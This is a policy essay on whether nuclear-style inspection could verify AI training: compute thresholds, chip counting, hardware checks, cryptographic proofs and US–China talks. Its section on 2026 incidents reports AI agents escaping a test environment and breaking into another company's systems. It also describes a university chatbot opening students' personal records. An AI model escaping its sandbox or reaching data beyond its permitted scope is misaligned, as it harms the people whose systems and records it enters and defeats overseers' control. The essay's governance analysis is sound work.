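|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rare and slow to make | About 20 million, from a few factories | Few very large ones | Scarce until someone publishes one | Scarce only briefly |
| Countability | By weight, with some error | One by one | One by one | Versions, but not copies | No unit |
| Visible traces | Isotopes in dust | None once the work is done | Power lines, cooling, heat | None | Papers, patents, job moves |
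| Copying | Impossible | Needs the most advanced factories | A year or more to build another | Minutes to hours | A conversation |
| Ownership | Governments and licensed firms | Mostly private firms | Mostly private firms | Private firms, or anyone once published | Individuals |
| Ageing | Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to halve | Outclassed in a few years | Lasts if refitted | Outclassed in a year or so | Quickly improved on |

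Chips are the best candidate for such inspections. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the machines that print them, and three companies make the fast memory they need. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker considers this supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Inspectors could also count chips by serial number, as they count sealed fuel assemblies at a power reactor, which would avoid the measurement errors that occur at reprocessing plants.

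A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium. Work does not use it up, and the same machine can do permitted work one month and forbidden work the next. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can tell the two apart afterwards because dust they swab from surfaces shows how highly the uranium was enriched, but swabbing a computer would not show what it had calculated.

Trained models are much harder to control. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fits on a single hard drive. Unlike enriched uranium, a model can be given away without reducing the owner's supply. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

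The comparison fails most seriously on research knowledge. An amateur could work out how a hydrogen bomb functions, but this mattered less than governments feared because he still had no plutonium. In AI, new knowledge reduces the computing a developer needs, so the spread of ideas gradually weakens any control on chips.

### A "significant quantity" of computing

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The AI equivalent would be the computation needed to train a model that governments consider dangerous. Nobody knows that figure, and there may not be a single one, since a model's abilities also depend on its data and design. One possible figure is 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above that level, until the Trump administration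 revoked the order in January 2025.

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second. If a training run achieves 40 per cent of that, each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The time a run takes is then

days = FLOP ÷ (chips × operations per second × 86,400).

With 10,000 chips, 10^26 FLOP takes about 290 days. With 100,000 chips it takes 29.

The IAEA aims to notice within a month if unused highly enriched uranium goes missing. Inspectors who made monthly visits to a data centre with 10,000 chips would have nine chances to notice the training run before it finished. With 100,000 chips, they might have one chance or none. A state that diverts uranium must still build a weapon, which gives other governments some extra time. A developer usually spends more weeks refining a newly trained model, but the model file can already be copied. Monthly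 visits are therefore too slow for the largest data centres, which would need instruments that report continuously.

Plutonium is also measured as a stock of material, while 10^26 FLOP is an amount of computation, about 2.9 million chip-days on these assumptions. Inspectors can estimate how much computation a company could do by counting its chips, but they also need to know what the chips were doing.

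Checking the count itself would be easy. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips in one building, and inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of noticing if 1,000 are missing. Under the sampling rule the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium, they would need to check only about 230 serial numbers. The missing 1,000 chips would take eight years to do 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could tolerate a much larger shortfall.

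### How fast does the yardstick age?

The IAEA has used 8 kg of plutonium as its threshold since the 1970s, and physics sets a minimum amount that a bomb needs. AI researchers, however, keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an often-quoted estimate based on 231 language models trained between 2012 and 2023. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year, though the uncertainty range is wide, from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

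Other estimates vary more widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate of about six for modern models but uses three in its own projection. The effect on the example after three years is as follows.

| Yearly improvement | Compute for the same capability | Chips needed to finish in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
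| None | 10^26 FLOP | 96,000 |
| 2 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 12,000 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 3,600 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 450 |

At the middle rate, a task that now needs one of the world's largest data centres would need only a fairly ordinary one. The table also leaves out improvements in chips. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that computing per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the same capability would become 4.5 times cheaper a year, or about 90 times cheaper after three years.

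The highest published rates call for caution. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, quotes estimates of up to 60 times a year. At that rate, a single chip could do the whole job in two weeks by the end of the third year, which is hard to believe for the field as a whole. Estimates vary partly because of how they are made. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less compute, and got results that varied widely from a handful of cases. Falling prices are also a poor guide, because they reflect cheaper hardware and what companies decide to charge as well.

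*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that two innovations could account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023, and that both help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and its training data. If new ideas continue to help large runs more, people with small data centres benefit less from them than the average rate of progress suggests, and a limit on large runs might slow the progress that would otherwise undermine it. The result is encouraging, but it relies on extrapolating from experiments, so it is a weak basis for a treaty.

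There are arguments for both raising and lowering the legal thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and puts extra duties on its developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports a recommendation to raise this threshold to 10^26. The *International AI Safety Report* says the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. *The Closing Window* argues that thresholds must come down because dangerous models will need less compute.

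The two proposals suit different purposes. A regulator who wants to examine the most advanced models each year should let the threshold rise with them. A treaty meant to prevent one particular capability, such as help with making a biological weapon, has to lower its threshold every year and inspect more places. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the threshold falls, inspectors could still monitor known data centres and track new chips, but would eventually be unable to find all the undeclared sites. *The Closing Window* concludes that control through computing would probably be infeasible if a consumer's graphics card were enough.

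### What carries over from nuclear, chemical and missile inspections?

Baker's study, written while he was a contractor for OpenAI, gives an early version of the optimistic case. He reviewed the methods, record and negotiation of inspections under three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American–Soviet missile treaties and bans on nuclear tests. He found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, although several weaker predecessors had failed, as in Iraq. He concluded that the foreseeable problems of checking very large training runs could be reduced to ones that governments had managed before.

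That conclusion depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up an initial, incomplete system that they could strengthen later. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be no higher than that of nuclear safeguards if the rules covered only large data centres. A clean record is also weaker evidence that inspections work than it seems, because few states have tried to cheat on the strongest systems. Baker acknowledges this about the missile treaties, where neither side is widely thought to have attempted the worst violation.

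Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, worked at a finer scale. She listed 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state and looked for an AI equivalent of each. She judged each one's technical difficulty, whether it needed international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could start. Three of her examples received quite different ratings:

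- **High feasibility:** a public database of AI developments, modelled on the one in which the IAEA collects news, scientific papers and company announcements. The agency's version gathers new material twice a day, and analysts check the entries. Researchers could build one for AI without asking anyone's permission.
- **Medium feasibility:** voluntary reports by AI companies, beyond the descriptions they already publish with new models.
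- **Low feasibility:** a confidential inventory of all the hardware in a data centre, like the list of nuclear material that every inspected plant must submit.

The inventory is probably the easiest of the three to check, since inspectors would be counting objects. But Krawec rates it low because no international body has the power to demand it. The database needs no such power, which makes it easy to start but unable to settle a dispute.

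The research group Epoch AI already uses public information to do part of what she proposes. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. Still, more than a fifth of the chips have no confirmed owner, and a gap that size would alarm an accountant at a nuclear plant. Mandatory declarations would close much of that gap.

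Hatz reviewed 43 works, found through academic databases and the web, that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Most of the writers who discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, and many turn to hardware controls instead. Hatz finds the comparison useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her selection probably favours that finding, because she left out works that made no recommendations or did not engage closely with a nuclear case, and some of the sharpest critics write short articles of that kind.

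Chemical inspections are a closer precedent for AI than nuclear inspections in one respect, because they deal mostly with private industry. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can also request an inspection of another member at short notice, and *Governing dual-use technologies* says the other member has no right to refuse. But Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Chemical inspectors mostly check whether a substance is present, whereas AI inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because the convention also covers chlorine, which is legal for treating water but illegal as a weapon, and chemical inspectors find such cases hard too.

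They examined 99 methods of checking compliance in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties' own officials carried out 95 per cent of inspections. Treaties among many states used an international body's inspectors in 47 per cent of cases, and such bodies relied on remote monitoring eight or nine times as often. Based on these findings, they propose a new AI inspectorate that would monitor computing continuously and send people when something looked wrong. The data cover what governments agreed to, which may differ from what worked, and the analysis came out of a two-day workshop. The proposal does fit the arithmetic above, in which monthly visits come too late.

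Staffing would be another difficulty. By one estimate, nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The American consultants of 1946 expected trouble recruiting inspectors even without having to compete with such salaries.

AI inspectors would lack the kind of measurement that missile inspectors relied on. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, which differed because the missiles carried different warheads. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. No instrument can determine from a model's weights whether the model is dangerous.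 Researchers are studying how models work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### Which checks exist today?

Ansari rated 20 proposed hardware checks by how close engineers are to being able to use them. The table shows a selection.

| Readiness | Check | What an inspector would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Usable now | Visits to data centres | Which chips are there |
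| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long |
| Usable now | Power meters | Roughly how hard a site is working |
| Needs engineering | A register of chips | Where each chip is supposed to be |
| Needs engineering | Timed signals | Roughly where a chip really is |
| Needs research | Counters built into chips | How many operations a chip has done |
| Needs research | Proof of training | Whether a run happened as declared |
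| Speculative | Joint approval by several governments | That all of them agreed to a run before it began |

"Usable now" means the technology exists. No international body is using it to inspect AI. The EU's threshold relies on figures that developers report themselves, as did the American order of 2023. Ansari found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

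To check a chip's location with timed signals, a server sends it a coded question, and the chip signs the answer with a key that only it holds. Signals can't travel faster than light, so if the answer comes back within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 km away. A few dozen reference servers might cover the world, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million over several years.

Some of the tools inspectors could use are less reliable than their accuracy figures suggest. In tests, software has recognised AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training runs, and the software misjudges 5 per cent of the training runs and 5 per cent of the other jobs. It would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six would be right. Inspectors could use such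 alarms to decide where to ask questions, but they would be too unreliable to justify accusing a government.

The checks a treaty would most need, counters built into chips, are also the furthest from ready. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. If work started now, they would be in place between 2032 and 2034. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year until 2032, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 2.4 × 10^23, which some 230 of today's chips could perform in a month.

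Ansari suggests that chip designers aim for the standard of an IAEA seal, which reveals tampering but does not prevent it. This is a sensible way to save time, because engineers can probably make a chip that records tampering sooner than one that makes it impossible.

### Learning the size of a computation without seeing the model

AI companies guard their weights and training methods more closely than most nuclear plants guard their designs, and governments have military reasons to keep them secret too. Missile inspectors faced a similar problem when they had to count warheads whose shape was secret. Under the New START treaty, the host opened the front of the missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count the bumps. A similar check is possible in AI, at least for measuring the size of a computation without revealing the weights or training methods.

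Daley imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a set size. Data centres would keep records that show any later alteration, and a joint technical office would compare them with the inventory of chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists events that would trigger closer examination, including computing that does not match the declaration, a missed report or credible information from a third party. Special nuclear inspections have been rare because asking for one amounts to an accusation. Automatic triggers could spare an AI inspectorate this difficulty.

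Inspectors could start by checking a data centre's electricity meter. A site with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 140 megawatts, including cooling, and would use about 97 gigawatt-hours in 29 days at full power. If the meter shows half of that, the site did not do 10^26 FLOP on those chips in that time. Meter readings would not expose anything about the model, but inspectors also couldn't use them to tell AI training from a climate simulation.

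For a closer check, the developer keeps snapshots of the weights during training and a list of the data used between them. Each time it saves a snapshot, it gives the inspectors a hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the weights. The hashes therefore commit the developer to one history of the run without revealing it.

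Afterwards the inspectors choose some stretches of the run at random and have them recomputed. If the run has 1,000 stretches and 100 of them did not happen as declared, rerunning 22 gives about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. That would take 2.2 per cent of the original computing. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, it would keep 10,000 chips busy for six days. The inspectors must allow for small differences between the original and recomputed results, because chips working in parallel round numbers in slightly different orders and rarely produce identical results.

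Whoever does the rerun has to load the real weights and data. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit has proposed using a neutral cluster of machines that both sides have examined and trust, and that would report only whether the results matched. This solves the secrecy problem if the two sides can agree on the machines, which might be as hard as agreeing on inspectors. Ansari says such methods still need research.

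### Proof by mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for a trusted machine. It lets someone prove that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a procedure in which a company publishes a code that stands for its model's weights. Each answer then comes with a proof that the model with that code produced it.

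It may seem impossible to check a calculation without repeating it, but there are shortcuts. Most of the work in an AI model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, or matrices. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Redoing the multiplication takes about 10^12 steps. The checker can instead pick a random column of zeros and ones, r, and test whether

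A × (B × r) = C × r.

This takes about 3 × 10^8 steps, several thousand times fewer. If C is wrong, each random choice exposes the error at least half the time, so after ten tries the chance of missing it is below one in a thousand. The checker in this example still sees A, B and C. To hide them and keep the test valid, the developer must do much extra cryptographic work.

That extra work is the main obstacle. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four AI vendors and found that none offered such proofs. Researchers have produced them for small models, but for the largest ones the extra computing is still orders of magnitude too great for commercial use. Training is harder to prove than answering a question because it involves far more steps.

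*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classifies proofs by what they certify. Some show that a given model produced a given answer. Others show that every step of a training run followed the declared data and weights, and these are most practical when a developer adjusts only a small part of an existing model. A third kind takes less computation and certifies only a property of the result, such as that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor picks. The computation this proof requires does not depend on how long training took, so it could suit very large runs, but it would not show inspectors how much computing went into the model.

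### Learning its purpose

Inspectors can measure the size of a training run but not its purpose, and the nearest substitute is to test what the model can do. Some chips, including the H100, have a sealed-off area where a program can run without anyone, even the chip's owner, seeing inside. Inspectors and the developer could agree on a test, such as a set of questions about making pathogens, and run it there on the secret weights. The chip would then sign a statement giving the result and the model's code. The same method might show that a particular dataset was not used or that a run stayed below a compute limit. According to Ansari, this equipment was not yet ready in April 2026 to cover the thousands of chips in a large training run.

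A signed result proves that a model got a certain score on a certain test, but not that the model is harmless. The test covers only what its designers thought of, and the owner may later train the model further. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem with reprocessing plants and deal with it by following the plutonium after it leaves, whereas AI inspectors would have to follow a file.

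## Would governments and AI companies accept inspection, and would it last?

AI companies asked for inspectors before any government offered to send them. In May 2023, days after praising the IAEA in the US Senate, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called *Governance of superintelligence*. They expected the world to need something like an IAEA for the most powerful AI systems. An international authority would inspect any project above a certain level of capability or computing, require audits and limit how companies released their models. Companies could begin by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and national governments could follow. The post gave no threshold or date, so it committed OpenAI to very little.

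### From one post to draft treaties

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed combining an inspection agency with an AI counterpart to the NPT in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Only countries that regulated their own developers well enough could own powerful chips, according to a September 2026 Foreign Affairs essay that Minval republished in Russian. Belfield explicitly assumes that computing power will keep driving AI progress. If better algorithms matter more than he expects, the scheme would weaken every year. Somebody would also have to decide which countries regulate well enough, and China would probably suspect that Washington had picked the judges.

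In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that fears superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, drafted a much stricter text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and research that brings superintelligence closer. About 960 H100 chips could complete a run of that size in a month, so inspectors would have to find sites a hundredth as large as those needed for 10^26 FLOP. To enforce the research ban, they would also have to monitor scientists' work, which the consultants of 1946 expected people to find obnoxious. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

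People who talk regularly to officials in Washington and Beijing have asked for less. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University belong to a US–Chinese expert dialogue that began in 2019. They published recommendations shortly before the Trump–Xi summit of September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants only humans to be able to launch AI-assisted cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang wants an explicit ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, a shared definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. The newspaper describes no role for inspectors, who would probably have little to check, because a rule about who gives an order in a crisis leaves little evidence in peacetime.

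Chinese and Western researchers addressed inspection on 24 November. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims that can be checked through outside oversight, mathematical proofs or the computing infrastructure. It proposes that they develop these methods together, and does not claim that the methods are ready. The paper treats checking as a shared engineering problem before either government has agreed to be checked. The IAEA did not have that advantage, since its member states negotiated the rules and the methods at the same time.

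### What do the critics dispute?

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a Chatham House comment, Afina and Lewis (2023) made the clearest case yet against copying the IAEA. They argued that everybody had seen what nuclear weapons do, whereas there was no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. They also argued that a bomb needs rare materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mostly software and would be difficult or impossible to contain. They would prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which makes companies test a drug in stages before selling it. Internationally, they favor a scientific panel like the one on climate change, or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, whose members revise the world's radio rules at regular conferences.

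Their point about software holds for finished models but is weaker for training the largest ones, which requires chips that inspectors could count. Their alternatives also address a somewhat different problem. A drug regulator can keep a product off its own country's market, but that kind of regulation wouldn't show Washington what a Chinese laboratory is training.

The Foreign Affairs essay reaches a similar conclusion for nearly the opposite reason. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA extraordinarily successful, except in Iraq, but think its success won't transfer to AI. The essay disputes that success, attributing much of the restraint to American pressure, cost and Israeli air strikes. It points out that India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb badly enough to get it. France and China didn't join the NPT until 1992. The record of secret programmes supports the essay, since inspectors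 missed Libya's and Syria's as well as Iraq's.

This criticism is more damaging to the plan for an AI agency than the one about software. Engineers might find a way to count chips, but if alliances and threats were the main things that stopped nuclear weapons from spreading, an AI agency without that backing would achieve much less than its supporters expect.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that the nuclear comparison makes people think about weapons, when most of AI's value lies in economic growth. This could make governments less willing to sign, because a country that gives up enrichment can still buy reactor fuel, while a country that gives up advanced AI might fall behind in medicine, manufacturing and much else. The freedom given up in the general trade, F, is therefore larger for AI than for enrichment.

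Röhrlich points out that most nuclear disputes were about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that states settled it by negotiating and learning, as they did with enrichment. She therefore rejects the popular objection that nuclear technology has a hard line and AI has none. The lack of an obvious line in AI is not by itself a reason to give up on inspection. She still refuses to offer the IAEA as a blueprint. Her history suggests that governments will compete to write the rules because whoever writes them leads the field.

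Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that such an agency may eventually be necessary because nearly everybody wants to stop AI from escaping control or helping to make biological weapons. But given the Iranian case, he doesn't expect it to settle rivalries between states.

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, argues for oversight that wouldn't require anyone to slow down. She audits AI systems, and at one university she found that a chatbot meant for general questions had been opening students' personal records. The engineers had fixed the fault but had not recorded it, because no rule required them to. She wants governments to require developers to register their most advanced models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline and admit independent auditors to their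 test systems. This avoids the objection that no country will stop first. But her plan depends on each country adopting it, so it does little for a government that distrusts its rival's auditors.

### What companies and governments had accepted by December 2026

| Arrangement | Who checks | Legal force | If someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' pledges, September 2026 | Outside evaluators working inside the company | None | Bad publicity |
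| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | An outside auditor | None | No penalty |
| EU AI Act, enforceable for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 | The European Commission | Law for models on the EU market | Fines, or removal from that market |
| US–China dialogue, agreed in 2026 | Nobody | None | No penalty |

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed on 12 September that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, and committed his own company to it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Someone stationed in a laboratory can learn much more than an inspector who visits once a month, and could in principle watch a training run as it happens. The weakness is that evaluators are there only at the company's invitation, and a company that removes them doesn't have to answer to anything like the IAEA's Board, as a state that keeps rejecting inspectors may have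 to.

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's directors, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

Only the EU has legal powers of this kind. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power closely resembles the IAEA's special inspection, which also starts when the information supplied is inadequate. Unlike the IAEA, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover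 or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

The Act excludes military uses. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so lawyers could argue about how far the Commission may look into a laboratory's internal test systems. August notes that the Act's duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems starts only in December 2027 and would not cover near misses.

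Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start official talks on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In September they agreed to hold the talks, called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue," by November, Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expects the two sides to compare how they test models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

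Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, stresses that the dialogue includes no verification or enforcement and is not arms control. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that arms control should not be its aim, and criticises a former official, Chris McGuire, for wanting agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries. The Center for American Progress falls between Brookings and McGuire. It proposed an "AI red phone" and a joint definition of the kind of threat that would make both countries slow down. Defining that threat in advance is a sensible first step, since governments can do it without yet giving anything up.

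Distrust between the United States and China limits even small steps. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recalls that the two countries once promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking with the "intent" of helping their companies, but neither trusted the other to judge intent. Any AI rule that depends on purpose, such as a ban on training a model "for" cyberattacks, would have the same flaw, while a rule about the amount of computing would avoid it.

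Trump has refused to slow AI development, saying in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The presidents announced no major breakthrough, and Washington had tightened controls on chip technology only days before (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

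Xi loses nothing by calling for coordination while the American president rejects it, so China's position is hard to test. Nobody knows whether Xi would let foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre. The Soviet Union made a similar offer in 1946, when it proposed banning atomic weapons first and discussing control later.

### Were the 2026 incidents AI's Iraq?

Nuclear inspections became more thorough after investigators found Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. August writes that OpenAI's teams had seen warning signs for weeks before any outsider knew. Anthropic then found intrusions by its own models, and by late September the two companies were reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

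The AI incidents resemble Iraq in that outsiders had relied on assurances from those they were supposed to check. But in 1991 the IAEA already had lawyers, inspectors and a governing board, so its staff could immediately start fixing the gaps Iraq had exposed. Even so, they needed six years to get the Additional Protocol. AI had no inspection agency to repair, much like nuclear technology in 1945, so the companies and the White House improvised.

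The incidents also did much less harm than Hiroshima. The Foreign Affairs essay argues that they are too remote from most people's lives to sustain the political pressure that long-term oversight needs. August mentions pressure from more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, who asked the US government to prepare a mechanism for a possible pause, and from over 3,000 economists and others, who signed a separate letter about the economic dangers. These were mostly specialists, though, and by December they had got only a voluntary accord from Washington.

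The Chernobyl reactor accident of April 1986 may be a better comparison. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish monitors detected the fallout. Within five months governments had negotiated a convention requiring states to notify others of accidents whose effects could cross borders, and it took effect that October. Governments had taken twelve years to set up the IAEA. Notification puts little burden on a government and doesn't threaten secret programmes, and each country wants to hear about the others' accidents.

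The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September is the same kind of arrangement, so incidents like these can probably produce such a result. But AI incidents can be harder to detect from abroad than nuclear accidents, whose fallout drifts over other countries' detectors. If agents escape in California and break into nothing in China, Beijing depends on Washington to report the escape, and Washington depends on the company to disclose it.

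### Who would be inspected, and who exempt?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons and mostly exempts those that have them. An AI agency could hardly copy that arrangement, because the largest training runs take place in the United States and China, and inspecting only other countries would miss most of the danger. Those two countries would have to accept inspection first, but they could also most easily prevent it, and both have a veto in the UN Security Council.

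Governments and AI companies might accept reciprocal inspections and offer nothing to anyone else. Such a deal would be simpler to negotiate, and Argentina and Brazil began this way. But most of the world would then bear the risks of AI without any right to see how its owners manage them. Resentment of the NPT suggests that countries outside the deal would comply with the parts they had to and refuse new duties, much as Brazil and Egypt refuse the Additional Protocol.

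Military AI would be the largest exemption from inspection. The NPT lets a state withdraw uranium from safeguards to fuel a submarine, and the EU's AI Act excludes defence altogether. Nuclear inspectors at least know how many kilograms have been withdrawn. If an army borrowed 50,000 chips from a civilian data centre, there would be no equivalent record unless inspectors were allowed to count the chips and ask where the missing ones went. Allowing this could be a reasonable minimum, even if inspectors never learned what the army did with the chips.

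Companies would resist inspection differently from states. If inspection delayed each new model by a month, a developer might lose a tenth of its customers in that month to a rival that wasn't inspected. If both were inspected, neither would gain on the other. Each therefore has a reason to oppose being inspected alone and to support inspection of everyone. Japanese and West German firms complained in 1967 that they would be inspected while their American competitors would not. The same incentive helps explain why Altman could match Amodei's pledge so quickly, and why both pledges would be harder to keep if a Chinese or open-source competitor refused to do the same.

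Even so, inspectors would have some claim to legitimacy. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* compares the heads of AI companies with an American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The head of an AI company likewise decides alone whether to release a model that strangers might misuse at scale. The comparison is loose, since misuse takes time and depends on other people's choices, but it identifies a gap in accountability that outside checks could fill. An AI agency would at first do badly on Buchanan and Keohane's other tests of legitimacy. It would lack consent, because the US government openly rejects global rules, and a new agency could not show that it brings more benefit than national regulators would.

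AI inspection could begin within countries. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) calls governing AI at home the harder and more urgent task. Nuclear history offers some support for starting there, because Euratom's inspectors were already at work when the NPT took effect. With national auditors in place, an international agency would also have trained staff to draw on and records to check. The risk is that each government comes to prefer auditors it controls.

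### Could the inspectors' data guide sabotage?

Iran fears that inspectors' findings could help the United States choose its next targets. Inspections of AI projects raise a similar problem, and some strategists already recommend attacking such projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will not let a rival gain dominance through AI. They expect that any attempt would provoke sabotage, from hidden cyberattacks on a training run to physical strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think it could keep the peace, as the fear of nuclear retaliation did.

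In that world, information from inspections could reassure a rival that no dangerous training run was under way, which would remove the reason to attack. It could also help the rival choose which building to hit and when. Satellites can already locate a data centre by its power lines, but an inspection would also reveal the layout of the cooling system, the security around the model's weights and how far a run had progressed.

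Timing is the hardest problem. Governments need to hear about a forbidden training run while they can still object, but early reports would also help a saboteur who wants to act before there is a finished model to copy. The largest runs may last only a month, so delaying every report by that long would protect the developer but make the warning useless. An agency could instead tell its members only whether a run matched its declaration. UNSCOM's relay stations in Iraq show how an outsider could get around such a rule. Coe and Vaynman's condition, that what inspectors learn must not help an attacker too much, applies here almost unchanged.

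The threat of sabotage could also push states towards inspection. If a government believes its data centres will be destroyed unless it can prove what they are doing, it is better off opening them to inspectors. It would be consenting under threat of force, and such threats worked against Iraq only while Iraq thought compliance would end the danger.

### What would leaving cost?

A country that leaves the NPT risks losing its reactor fuel. Leaving an AI agreement could carry a similar penalty for most countries, because they buy all their advanced chips abroad or rent computing from foreign companies. If the few firms that make the chips supplied only members, a country that left would feel the loss within a year or two, as its chips aged.

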